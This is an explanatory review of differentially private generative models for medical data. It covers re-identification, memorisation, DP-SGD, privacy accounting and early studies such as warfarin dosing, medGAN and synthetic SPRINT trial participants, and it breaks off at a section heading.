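# Differentially private generative models for medical data: what they protect, what they cost and how they are tested

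## Patient records, generative models and differential privacy

A differentially private generative model is a program that learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial ones, called synthetic data, under a mathematical limit on how much its output can depend on any single real record. In medicine, the real records are hospital charts, trial results, scans and doctors' notes.

Hospitals and trial sponsors hold a lot of data that outside researchers could use, but privacy law often prevents them from sharing it. They might instead share a synthetic dataset, which has the same format as the original, so researchers can run their usual software on it, but has no rows that describe real people. Whether this works depends on two competing requirements: the synthetic data must serve the purpose the real data would have served (their utility), and outsiders must be able to learn little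 from them about the patients in the original.

### Why removing names is not enough

For decades the usual way to share patient records was to delete names, addresses and insurance numbers and release the rest. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known failure of this method in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained a medical file on more than 135,000 people that its owners considered anonymous. She bought a voter register, matched the two on zip code, date of birth and sex, and found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts.

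In *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) attribute the weakness to the fact that almost every row is unique once a dataset has enough columns, so anyone who knows a few facts about a person can find that person's row. Health records have many columns, and Behre and colleagues count date of admission, length of stay, diagnosis and treating physician among the risky ones. A co-worker may know several of these, or a local newspaper may report them. According to *Re-identification potential of structured health data*, matching records with newspaper reports identified nearly half of the accident patients in one public dataset, which its owners had anonymised under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

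*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites a review that found only six publicised re-identification attacks on health data, most of them by researchers trying to show that it could be done. Only one of the six targeted data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and the attackers identified about one patient in 7,700. The risk from a carefully de-identified file may therefore be small, especially if the file stays in a secure environment where nobody can link it to other data.

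Careful anonymization can damage the data. The best-known method, k-anonymity, coarsens or deletes values until every row shares its identifying values with at least k − 1 others. Gadotti and colleagues cite work in which even k = 2, one of the weakest settings, severely damaged datasets with 10 to 15 identifying columns. The custodian also has to guess which columns an attacker might know. Two releases that are each k-anonymous may no longer be so when combined.

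### How a generator can leak

Synthetic data avoid the matching problem, since no synthetic row corresponds to a person. A hospital trains a generative model on its records, keeps the records, and publishes what the model produces. Medical researchers have mostly used three kinds of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator learns to tell real records from artificial ones. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image, so it can turn pure noise into a new image. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, or the next code in a patient's history, and builds a new note or history one item at a time.

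These training methods don't prevent a model from storing individual records and reproducing them. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with scans in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They trained diffusion models on knee MRI, brain MRI, coronary CT and X-ray images, and had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. They searched for copies using a separate network that can recognize an image even if it has been rotated, flipped or slightly changed in contrast. On average, 37.2% of the training images were copied, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies.

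The significance of these figures depends on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues set the threshold so that only 5% of training images had an equally close match among real scans held out from training. For the X-rays, the training, held-out and synthetic sets each contained 10,000 images, which makes the comparison fair. The model had memorised 32.6% of its X-ray training images, more than six times the 5% that had a match among the held-out scans.

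A GAN that the same group trained on the X-rays produced practically no copies. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) summarises similar results from elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues, for example, extracted over a thousand training images from general-purpose diffusion models and judged such models much less private than GANs. Larger datasets, smaller models and shorter training all reduced copying in the experiments of Dar and colleagues, but none of these gives a hospital a figure it can rely on. Clinical notes are full of rare sequences, and *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* explains that the danger with language models is greatest for such sequences, which a model can memorise without overfitting.

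A synthetic dataset can also leak without containing a single copy. Gadotti and colleagues distinguish three types of attack on data of this kind:

- In *membership inference*, the attacker already holds a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data.
- In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the released data to learn another, such as an HIV diagnosis.
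- In *reconstruction*, the attacker rebuilds whole training records from the release, and can then match them to names much as Sweeney did.

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis, even though the attacker already has the record. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone in its training data has cancer. Membership inference also matters as a benchmark, because if nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, the release can't have revealed much that depended on that record's inclusion.

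### The definition

Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, turns this last thought into a definition. Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Run the same procedure M on both. M has to involve random choices, so each run could end in many different outputs. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the form of the definition that has since become standard in machine learning. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

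Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole process of training a generator and drawing synthetic data from it. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without that record, and at ε = 1, about 2.7 times. At ε = 0 (with δ also zero), no record has any influence, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless because it cannot reflect the data at all.

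The number δ (delta) is a small allowance by which the ε limit may fail, and it should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of patients. Suppose a hospital picked one patient at random and published that patient's entire record. This procedure would expose someone every time, but it would still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because any given patient would have only a 1/n chance of exposure.

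DP is a property of the procedure, not of the data it produces, so nobody can determine a synthetic file's ε by inspecting it. By contrast, k-anonymity is a property of the data and can be checked in the file itself. The DP guarantee also covers the worst case, holding for the most unusual patient imaginable and against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and has unlimited computing power.

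### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, the algorithm that Abadi and colleagues described in their 2016 paper. Ordinary training proceeds by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a group of records and works out a gradient for the group, which shows in what direction, and how strongly, the network's error changes with its parameters. It then moves the parameters a little way so as to reduce the error. One could train a network like this and add noise to the finished parameters. But in general nobody knows a tight limit on how far a single record can shift those parameters, and enough noise for the worst conceivable case would destroy the model. DP-SGD works on the gradients instead, because a record can affect the network only through its gradient:

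1. Pick a group of records at random. Each of the N records in the dataset enters with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected size of the group.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the group.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length (norm) C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L to get a noisy average.
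5. Move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and start again.

Suppose C = 1 and the group consists of three patients with gradient norms of 0.5, 2 and 10. The third patient is probably unusual, since a large gradient tends to come from a record that the network fits poorly. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged, halves the second and cuts the third to a tenth of its length, so the norms become 0.5, 1 and 1. If all three gradients point the same way, the third patient's share of the total drops from 80% (10 out of 12.5) to 40% (1 out of 2.5), and the first patient's rises from 4% to 20%.

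When each patient's gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1, adding or removing one patient's record changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and noise on that scale can hide the change. But clipping also causes much of the loss in accuracy. A rare disease appears in training as a few large gradients among many small ones, and shrinking those gradients makes the disease harder for the network to learn. Gadotti and colleagues note that DP is less accurate for under-represented groups and poorly suited to studying rare diseases.

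With σ = 1, the noise added to each coordinate of the sum is as large as the largest total contribution any patient can make. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, while each patient's contribution has a length of at most 1. Training succeeds only because the gradients of many patients agree and add up, while the noise is drawn afresh at each step and largely cancels out. The amount of noise added to the sum does not depend on the size of the group, so the average over 3,000 patients has a thousandth of the noise of an average over three. DP therefore works better on large datasets than on the small ones that are common in medicine.

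Each step uses the patients' data again and consumes more of the privacy budget, so the developers need a privacy accountant, a calculation that adds up the privacy loss over all steps. The total depends heavily on how it is calculated. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run with q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, in which each record takes part about a hundred times. Simply adding up the ε of each step would give a total in the hundreds. The best general theorem of the time reduced it to 9.34, and their own method, the moments accountant, reduced it to 1.26. The moments accountant tracks the distribution of the privacy loss (through its moments) instead of carrying only an ε and a δ from one step to the next. It also counts the random choice of records as protection, since an attacker cannot know in which steps a given patient took part.

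All three calculations apply to the same training run, so the actual leakage is the same and only the proof has improved. A stated ε is therefore an upper limit, which a later analysis may lower. In the bound that Abadi and colleagues prove, ε grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so quadrupling the steps doubles it. The limit also holds only if the code does what the proof assumes. Gadotti and colleagues mention generators that were supposed to be differentially private but still left unusual patients open to attack.

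### Why the generator itself needs no noise

DP has a property called post-processing. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that no computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken the privacy guarantee, provided it does not use the original data again.

In a GAN, only the discriminator needs to be trained with DP-SGD, because only the discriminator takes real records as input. The generator learns from the discriminator's scores on artificial records, so everything it learns about the patients comes through the discriminator's parameters. DP-SGD makes those parameters private, so training the generator counts as post-processing and needs no clipping or noise. *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) states the principle for networks in general, that if the gradients computed from the data are private, the resulting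 model is private too.

Applying differential privacy only to the discriminator does not work for diffusion models and language models, because the network that generates the data also trains on the real records. Even in a GAN, it protects only the information that reaches the generator through the discriminator. If the developers also compute, say, the highest value in each column or the share of patients with each diagnosis from the real records, and build these into the generator, they must count that use of the data against the privacy budget.

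Post-processing also means that, once training is over, the hospital can draw any number of synthetic patients at any time without increasing ε. This is not true of generators in general. Gadotti and colleagues cite experiments by Annamalai and colleagues in which the privacy and utility of synthetic data depended heavily on how many records the researchers drew. If the hospital retrains the generator on the same patients, however, it uses more of the privacy budget, and the privacy losses add up.

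### What ε means for an attacker

An ε of 1 or 4 means little by itself, but one step leads from the definition to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker has some rule, however clever, for deciding from the synthetic data whether a certain patient was in the training set. Let S be the set of all outputs for which the rule gives the answer "yes". If the patient was in the training set, the probability that the output falls into S is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR). If the patient was not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Put these into the definition and it becomes

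TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With a δ small enough to ignore, the limits are as follows.

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

An attacker who guesses at random and wrongly flags one in every hundred outsiders will also find one in every hundred members. At the same false alarm rate, the best possible attacker finds fewer than three in every hundred members at ε = 1, may find more than half at ε = 4, and according to the formula could find all of them at ε = 10.

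Researchers disagree about which values of ε are safe. Gadotti and colleagues report Dwork and Smith's view that ε should not exceed about 1.1, at which an attack can work at most three times better than it would without the patient's record. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the protection strong when ε is below 1 and reasonable when it is below 10. The higher limit was chosen for practical reasons. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* and found that models could keep clinically acceptable performance at an ε of about 10, while an ε of about 1 often greatly reduced accuracy.

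Defenders of larger ε values point out that the attacker in the proof is far stronger than any real one. This attacker knows the whole dataset except for one record, or even one bit, whereas a real attacker may have only the synthetic file and a few facts about the target. This defence is reasonable, and synthetic data with ε = 10 may well be safe in practice. But the evidence for its safety has to come from something other than the formula, such as attacks that researchers have tried without success.

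The privacy limit applies to every patient separately, and such attacks cannot easily replace that protection. Knolle and colleagues show why this matters in a study of diagnostic classifiers, not generators. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients and compared how confident the models were about a record when it had been in the training data and when it had not. Averaged over all records, the attack did hardly better than guessing, so a hospital that tested only the average would have missed the few patients for whom it was almost always right. With the largest model they tried on a set of skin photographs, the attack was this accurate for about one record in ten.

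### One record or one patient

The definition compares two datasets that differ by one record, and what counts as a record, called the unit of privacy, has to be chosen. It may be one table row, one image, one note, or everything the dataset contains about one patient. This choice can matter more than the choice of ε. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, has 224,313 images from 64,539 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. EMBED, a mammography collection, has about 21 images per patient. If each image is a record, the stated ε describes the protection given to a single image, not to the patient.

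The rule for converting one into the other is called group privacy, and it follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Suppose a patient has two records. Let P₂ be the probability of some set of outputs when both are in the training data, P₁ the probability when one is, and P₀ when neither is. Then

P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀ + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

For a patient with two records, ε doubles and δ is multiplied by 1 + e^ε. For a patient with k records, ε is multiplied by k and δ by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε). If a patient has five images, a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per image becomes ε = 5 and δ of about 0.00086 for the patient. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, that δ is well above 0.0001, which is one divided by the number of patients. For a woman with 21 mammograms, ε = 1 per image gives no useful privacy guarantee.

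These converted figures are upper limits and can overstate the privacy loss. When Knolle and colleagues trained classifiers with DP at the level of single records, most patients with several records still stayed within the limit for one record. Some exceeded it at ε = 1, and the researchers concluded that full protection requires DP at the level of the patient. One way to provide this is to cap the number of records per patient and combine all of a patient's gradients into one before clipping. The dataset then counts as having fewer units (23,253 in EMBED instead of 480,323), so the noise is larger relative to the data.

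The unit can even be a whole hospital. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss consortia in which each hospital might want all of its patients protected as a block. But the best current techniques, such as training a large language model further with DP, typically need at least tens of thousands of units, and a dataset from that many hospitals would be very hard to obtain. The chosen unit may also fail to cover all of a patient's information. A patient registered under two numbers has twice the stated ε, and a hereditary condition may appear in the records of several relatives. In such cases, group privacy ensures that the protection weakens gradually instead of vanishing at once. Before comparing the ε of two studies, one has to check the unit in each, and also whether "differ by one record" means adding a record or replacing one, since a guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong at the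 same ε.

### What DP leaves open

DP limits how much the output can reveal about a patient as a result of that patient's record being in the training data. It does not limit what anyone can learn from the data about people in general and then apply to that patient. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference with tuberculosis. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record, including the tuberculosis diagnosis, was in the training data.

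In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a generative model of health records trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. They gave the model the beginning of a patient's history, with every code for a sensitive condition removed, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the model's continuations contained that condition. When the model received only demographic data such as age and sex, they flagged nobody. When it also received the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental-health conditions, and about 72% of these flags were correct, although only 6% of patients had such a condition.

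Some of this may be a serious leak, but one patient whom the model flagged for HIV had a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which is common in people with HIV, and a doctor might have drawn the same conclusion. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls and an emergency visit, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because nothing in the history pointed to alcohol, but falls and drinking do go together, so even this case is arguable. DP would have limited the prediction if it came from the patient's own record, but not if it came from thousands of other patients, just as it would not have limited the inference about HIV.

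A high success rate in attribute inference therefore proves nothing unless we know how well the attacker would have done without the target's record. Researchers disagreed over this point in one of the first medical studies, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Gadotti and colleagues also describe later work by Jayaraman and Evans, in which attackers who could only query a model learned no more about their targets than they could have worked out from general knowledge of the population. Such inferences can still cause harm. An insurer could use a pattern found in synthetic data to turn down an applicant who probably has HIV, and keeping the applicant's record out of the training data would not have prevented this.

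## From warfarin dosing to the first private patient generators, 2014 to 2019

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) started the argument over warfarin with *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, the first full test of differential privacy in a medical application. They measured how much an attacker could learn from a private model and how the model's errors would affect patients.

Warfarin prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. Too little may lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it after blood tests. To improve on this, an international consortium collected the genotypes, background and eventual dose of patients at 21 sites and fitted a linear regression, a formula that predicts the dose as a weighted sum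 of the patient's characteristics. Fredrikson and colleagues treated this public dataset as if it were secret, using 2,644 patients for training and 853 for testing.

### Privacy against patient safety

Their attack, which they called model inversion, runs the formula backwards to guess a patient's genotype. In its strongest version, the attacker knows the patient's dose and everything else in the record except the genotype. The attacker computes the dose the formula predicts for each possible genotype, then picks the genotype whose prediction is closest to the real dose, after allowing for how common each genotype is. This gave the right VKORC1 variant for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. The attack was only about 3 percentage points less accurate for patients outside the training set, so roughly 19 of the 22 points gained over that baseline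 came from the general relation between the gene and the dose. An attacker can use that relation against anyone who takes warfarin, and DP's guarantee does not cover it.

Fredrikson and colleagues then tried two private methods. One added noise to the error function that the regression minimises. The other produced synthetic data without a neural network. It sorted patients into cells by their characteristics, made the cell counts private and generated artificial patients from those counts. At an ε of 1 or less, the attack on the private regression did no better on training patients than on others, and for VKORC1 it did only about 5 points better than guessing. At ε = 5 the attack again did better on training patients, and by ε = 20 the protection had almost gone. The synthetic data leaked more about VKORC1 than the private regression at every ε.

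To find out how the noise would affect patients, they simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the test group and used a physiological model to compute how each one's clotting would respond to warfarin over 90 days. One arm started on the standard 10 mg a day, another on the dose from the ordinary formula, and a third on the dose from a private formula. The formula set the dose for two days and influenced it for five more, after which all three arms followed the same rules. Even so, at an ε of 5 or less the private formulas led to more strokes and deaths than the fixed dose, with mortality up to 1.26 times as high. They improved on it only at an ε of 20 or more. At any ε low enough to stop the attack, patients would therefore have been better off with the fixed dose, which reveals no genetic data because it uses none.

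Much of this harm came from the particular methods used. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment on the same data with a simpler method. They added a penalty to the regression to keep its coefficients small, then added noise to the finished coefficients. Unlike a neural network, a penalised regression has a known, tight limit on how far one record can shift the result, so a little noise is enough. The new formulas were accurate even at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error fell from 22.57 to 1.82 in a version that tuned its settings on the data without counting the privacy loss from tuning. A version with settings fixed in advance came within 0.1 of 1.82.

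But the more accurate formula was also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the attack found the right VKORC1 variant for 45% of patients, up from 35% with the old method. The 35% is no better than guessing, so the old formula had protected the genotypes mainly because it was so inaccurate. Wu and colleagues proved under mild assumptions that if the best possible formula can be inverted, any private method reveals more to an attacker as its formula gets closer to the best one. They left open whether this should count as a loss of privacy.

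By the definition of DP it should not, since most of the gain does not depend on the patient's own record. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) reports a cleaner test on the same data. It tests whether an attacker can tell which of three models the hospital has released, each corresponding to one of the patient's possible VKORC1 variants. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the coefficients gave meaningful protection against this attack and kept the dosing error satisfactory. A usable private formula for warfarin therefore exists, but it still allows anyone who knows a patient's dose to make a fair guess at the patient's variant.

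### medGAN and its small privacy tests

The warfarin formula had 14 inputs, whereas a hospital record may contain any of a thousand diagnosis codes. Choi, Biswal and colleagues introduced medGAN to generate whole lists of these codes in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Each list is a row of zeros and ones, which a GAN cannot easily produce because its training works by small continuous changes. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's row into 128 numbers and expands it again. The generator makes new sets of 128 numbers, the second half of the autoencoder expands them into codes, and the discriminator compares the results with real patients' records. A doctor who scored 50 real and 50 synthetic records found most equally realistic. The few exceptions included a synthetic patient with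 both prostate cancer and a menopausal disorder.

medGAN had no differential privacy. Choi and colleagues considered a proof too difficult for a GAN and relied on two experiments with MIMIC-III, a public dataset of 46,520 intensive-care patients.

In the attribute test, the attacker knew whether about 370 training patients had certain codes, looked up the most similar synthetic patients, and guessed the other codes by majority vote. With 8 to 16 known codes, the attacker found less than 10% of the remaining diagnoses, and fewer than 20% of the guesses were right. But this attacker was very weak, because the experimenters chose the known codes at random from all 1,071, and the average patient has only about 11 of them. An attacker with 16 random codes therefore knows, on average, only 0.17 of the patient's diagnoses, and the rest of the codes are for diseases the patient does not have. A colleague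 or neighbour would usually know something more useful.

To test whether an attacker could tell who was in the training data, Choi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of training patients and outsiders, and identified a patient as a training patient if some synthetic record was close enough. About 50% of these identifications were correct, no better than guessing. The figure rose to about 80% when the attacker held fewer than a hundred records, and they concluded that an attacker who concentrates on a few patients is more dangerous. But the rule judges each record separately, so its expected accuracy cannot depend on how many other records the attacker has. With so few patients, the 80% probably comes from a handful of matches. The experiment was too small either to show a leak or to rule one out for unusual patients.

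### The intensive-care generator and TSTR

Later in 2017, Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch trained a generator of patient data with DP-SGD in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. It produced bedside monitor readings of oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure for every 15 minutes of a patient's first four hours in intensive care, so each patient consisted of 64 numbers. The real data came from eICU, an American dataset of about 200,000 patients, of whom 17,693 remained after the researchers dropped everyone with a missing value. The requirement for complete blood pressure readings excluded the most people, because these readings require an invasive measurement.

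Both networks in this GAN are recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one time step at a time and retain information from earlier steps. The GAN is also conditional: it is given labels and must generate a patient who fits them. The labels specify whether each reading will cross a danger threshold, such as a heart rate above 100, in the following hour.

People can't reliably judge by eye whether such sequences are realistic, so Hyland and colleagues proposed a test called "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR). They generated a synthetic dataset, trained a classifier on it to predict the labels, and scored the classifier on real patients left out of the GAN's training data. Choi and colleagues had already run much the same test for each diagnosis code without naming it. Other work, such as *Time Series Generative Adversarial Networks*, later used the test under the name TSTR.

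The results below are given as AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient who will have the event above a random patient who will not, so guessing would give 0.5. AUPRC is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about the share of patients who have the event, shown in brackets.

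| Event in the next hour | AUROC: real | ordinary synthetic | private synthetic | AUPRC: real | ordinary synthetic | private synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 95 (16%) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Heart rate below 70 (26%) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Heart rate above 100 (18%) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Breathing rate below 13 (26%) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
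| Breathing rate above 20 (10%) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure below 70 (39%) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Blood pressure above 110 (5%) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The private data score fairly well on AUROC, which surprised Hyland and colleagues, but worse on AUPRC, especially for rare events. Using private synthetic data reduced AUPRC for high blood pressure from 0.86 to 0.26. AUROC depends on the false alarm rate, while AUPRC depends on the proportion of alarms that are false, which matters more to a nurse who has to answer them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will have high blood pressure, and that an alarm catches 40 of them but also goes off for 10% of the others. The nurse would then answer 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones.

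Replacing real data with synthetic data generated without DP lowered AUPRC by 0.24 on average, and adding DP lowered it by another 0.09. Because most of the loss occurred before DP was added, a better generator might have helped more than a larger ε.

The same method did much worse on handwritten digits. A classifier trained on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 was right 97.5% of the time when the images were generated without DP, but only 75% of the time with DP at ε = 1 and 77% at ε = 2. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the medical results were better because all seven medical tasks were about extreme readings. The private generator produced too many such readings, but this error may have done little damage on those tasks. If so, the same synthetic patients could be much less useful for questions about ordinary readings.

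### A guarantee with a large δ

The guarantee stated by Hyland and colleagues may be much weaker than its ε of 0.5 suggests, because δ could be as high as 0.0098, more than 170 times the reciprocal of the number of patients. A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of 0.0098 would satisfy the definition with the same δ and ε = 0, which on paper is a better guarantee, but it would expose about 173 of the 17,693 patients. The training set was smaller, because some patients had to be kept for validation and testing. Hyland and colleagues do not give its size, but if it contained 60% of the patients, about 104 would be exposed.

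Their GAN did not do this. With DP-SGD, δ mostly covers cases in which the privacy loss somewhat exceeds ε, and the same training run satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. They could have reported the ε for δ = 0.00001, and it might have been acceptable. Without that figure, their ε of 0.5 cannot be compared with the ε of studies that used a small δ.

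The calculation covers only the gradients of the discriminator, but Hyland and colleagues also used real data elsewhere. They saved a version of the synthetic data every 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and kept the one that produced the best classifiers, as scored on real validation patients. This choice probably revealed little about those patients, but it did add to the privacy loss.

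The labels are a more serious gap. To generate a dataset, they took the real training patients' labels and had the GAN produce a sequence for each patient's set. If only one patient had a certain combination of labels, that combination would appear in the synthetic data if the patient was in the training set and could not appear otherwise, so no ε would cover it. This would be easy to fix because seven yes-or-no labels have only 128 combinations. One could add noise to the number of patients with each combination, draw the labels from the noisy counts, and count this step toward the privacy budget.

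Hyland and colleagues checked whether their GANs memorised patients, for example by testing whether the synthetic data as a whole were closer to the training patients than to the test patients. They found no sign of memorisation, but a comparison of whole datasets could easily miss a few exposed individuals. They report these checks only for the non-private models, and they ran no attack on the private generator.

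### Synthetic participants for a blood pressure trial

They took the idea of adding noise only to the discriminator from a July 2017 preprint, later published as Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*. That study used data from SPRINT, a trial that compared two targets for systolic blood pressure, below 120 and below 140. A medical journal had held a public competition to reanalyse SPRINT, but every entrant had to sign a data use agreement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues wanted synthetic participants that researchers could explore without signing one.

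They used the 6,502 participants with complete records for the first 12 measurements, and split them into 6,000 for training and 502 for testing. Each record contains the systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and number of medications at each visit, for a total of 36 numbers. The generator takes a treatment arm as input and produces a synthetic participant for that arm. They trained it once without differential privacy and once with DP-SGD, at ε = 3.5 and δ below 0.00001.

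The noise makes a private GAN's output vary from epoch to epoch, so they drew synthetic participants from several good epochs instead of relying on the last. Choosing these epochs required real data, and here they did count the privacy loss. They allotted an ε of 0.05 to each model included, 0.5 altogether, which brings the total to 4. With 6,000 training participants, their δ is also less than a tenth of 1/6,000. This is a much more careful guarantee than that of Hyland and colleagues, although its ε is eight times as large.

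To check whether the synthetic data preserved the relations between columns, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues computed the correlation of every pair of columns in the real data and in the synthetic data. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.96 for the ordinary generator and 0.92 for the private one. These are good results, but rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it would still have been 1 if DP had halved every correlation in the data.

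Three clinicians then each rated the realism of 100 charts, half of them real, out of 10. The synthetic charts averaged 5.18 and the real ones 5.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The article does not specify whether the synthetic charts came from the private or the ordinary generator, so the scores cannot count as evidence about DP. They are also weak evidence of realism, since even the real charts scored only about half the maximum. One of the clinicians was an author of the article, though the review was blinded.

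In a version of TSTR, they trained four types of classifier to predict a participant's treatment arm. The classifiers trained on private synthetic participants also worked when tested on the 502 real participants, with some loss of accuracy, as expected from the noise. They relied on similar features to classifiers trained on real data. The task is easy because the two arms had different blood pressure targets, and the clinicians could identify a real participant's arm 77% of the time.

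A second experiment, closer to medical prediction, tested whether classifiers could recognise patients with heart failure in MIMIC from the first five readings of nine vital signs. Classifiers trained on private synthetic patients did about as well as those trained on real ones. The number of patients is uncertain because the article gives 8,260 in one place and 7,222 in another.

These experiments support the modest use that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues proposed, exploring synthetic data first and then confirming any finding on the real data, but they do not show that synthetic data could replace the trial. The organisers stopped SPRINT early because intensive treatment reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The 36 columns do not include these events, so nobody could reproduce the main result from them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues expected that records mixing codes, categories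 and measurements would need further methods, and developers of later GANs worked on that problem from 2018.

### What ε = 4 would mean for an insurance premium

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues explain their guarantee with the example of John, who pays $3,000 a year for health insurance. Of this, $9 covers his 0.03% risk of a stroke that would cost $30,000. John has poorly controlled high blood pressure, and a medical study finds that this triples the risk. His insurer can now estimate his risk at 0.09% even if he never took part, and DP does not prevent that. If John did take part, the study data might also reveal something specific to him that puts his risk at 20%. They write that with ε = 1 the insurer's estimate can at most double, to 0.18%.

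The doubling comes from approximating e^ε as 1 + ε, which works for small values such as 0.1. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at the total of ε = 4 that they used on SPRINT it is about 55. They also add the new cost of a stroke to the full $3,000 without subtracting the old $9 already included in it. The figures below correct both points.

| | Highest stroke estimate | Cost of stroke cover | Premium |
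|---|---|---|---|
| John stays out of the study | 0.09% | $27 | $3,018 |
| He takes part, ε = 1, by the approximation | 0.18% | $54 | $3,045 |
| He takes part, ε = 1, exact | 0.24% | $73 | $3,064 |
| He takes part, ε = 4, exact | 4.9% | $1,474 | $4,465 |

At ε = 1, taking part could cost John up to $46 a year, instead of the $27 in the article. At ε = 4, it could cost him up to $1,447, which few people would call negligible. He would still have some protection, since an insurer who knew about the 20% risk would charge him $8,991. The $46 and $1,447 limits apply to the insurer's average estimate over all the outputs the random training could have produced, and δ adds at most 30 cents.

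The real leak may have been far smaller than this limit. An attack on the private generator could have helped estimate its size, but Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report none. They preferred a proof because nobody can anticipate every future attack. That is a good reason to have one, but at ε = 4 the proof alone still allows a large leak. They also warned that the proof holds only if the implementation is correct, and called for work on ways to test this.

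## Private generators for whole health records, from 2018

The SPRINT data contained 36 numbers for each participant, all measured at scheduled visits. An ordinary hospital record also contains diagnosis codes, categories such as sex or type of insurance, and results from tests that doctors order only when they see a reason to. From 2018, several groups tried to generate such records with DP, mostly by redesigning the GAN.

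### What makes a whole record hard to generate

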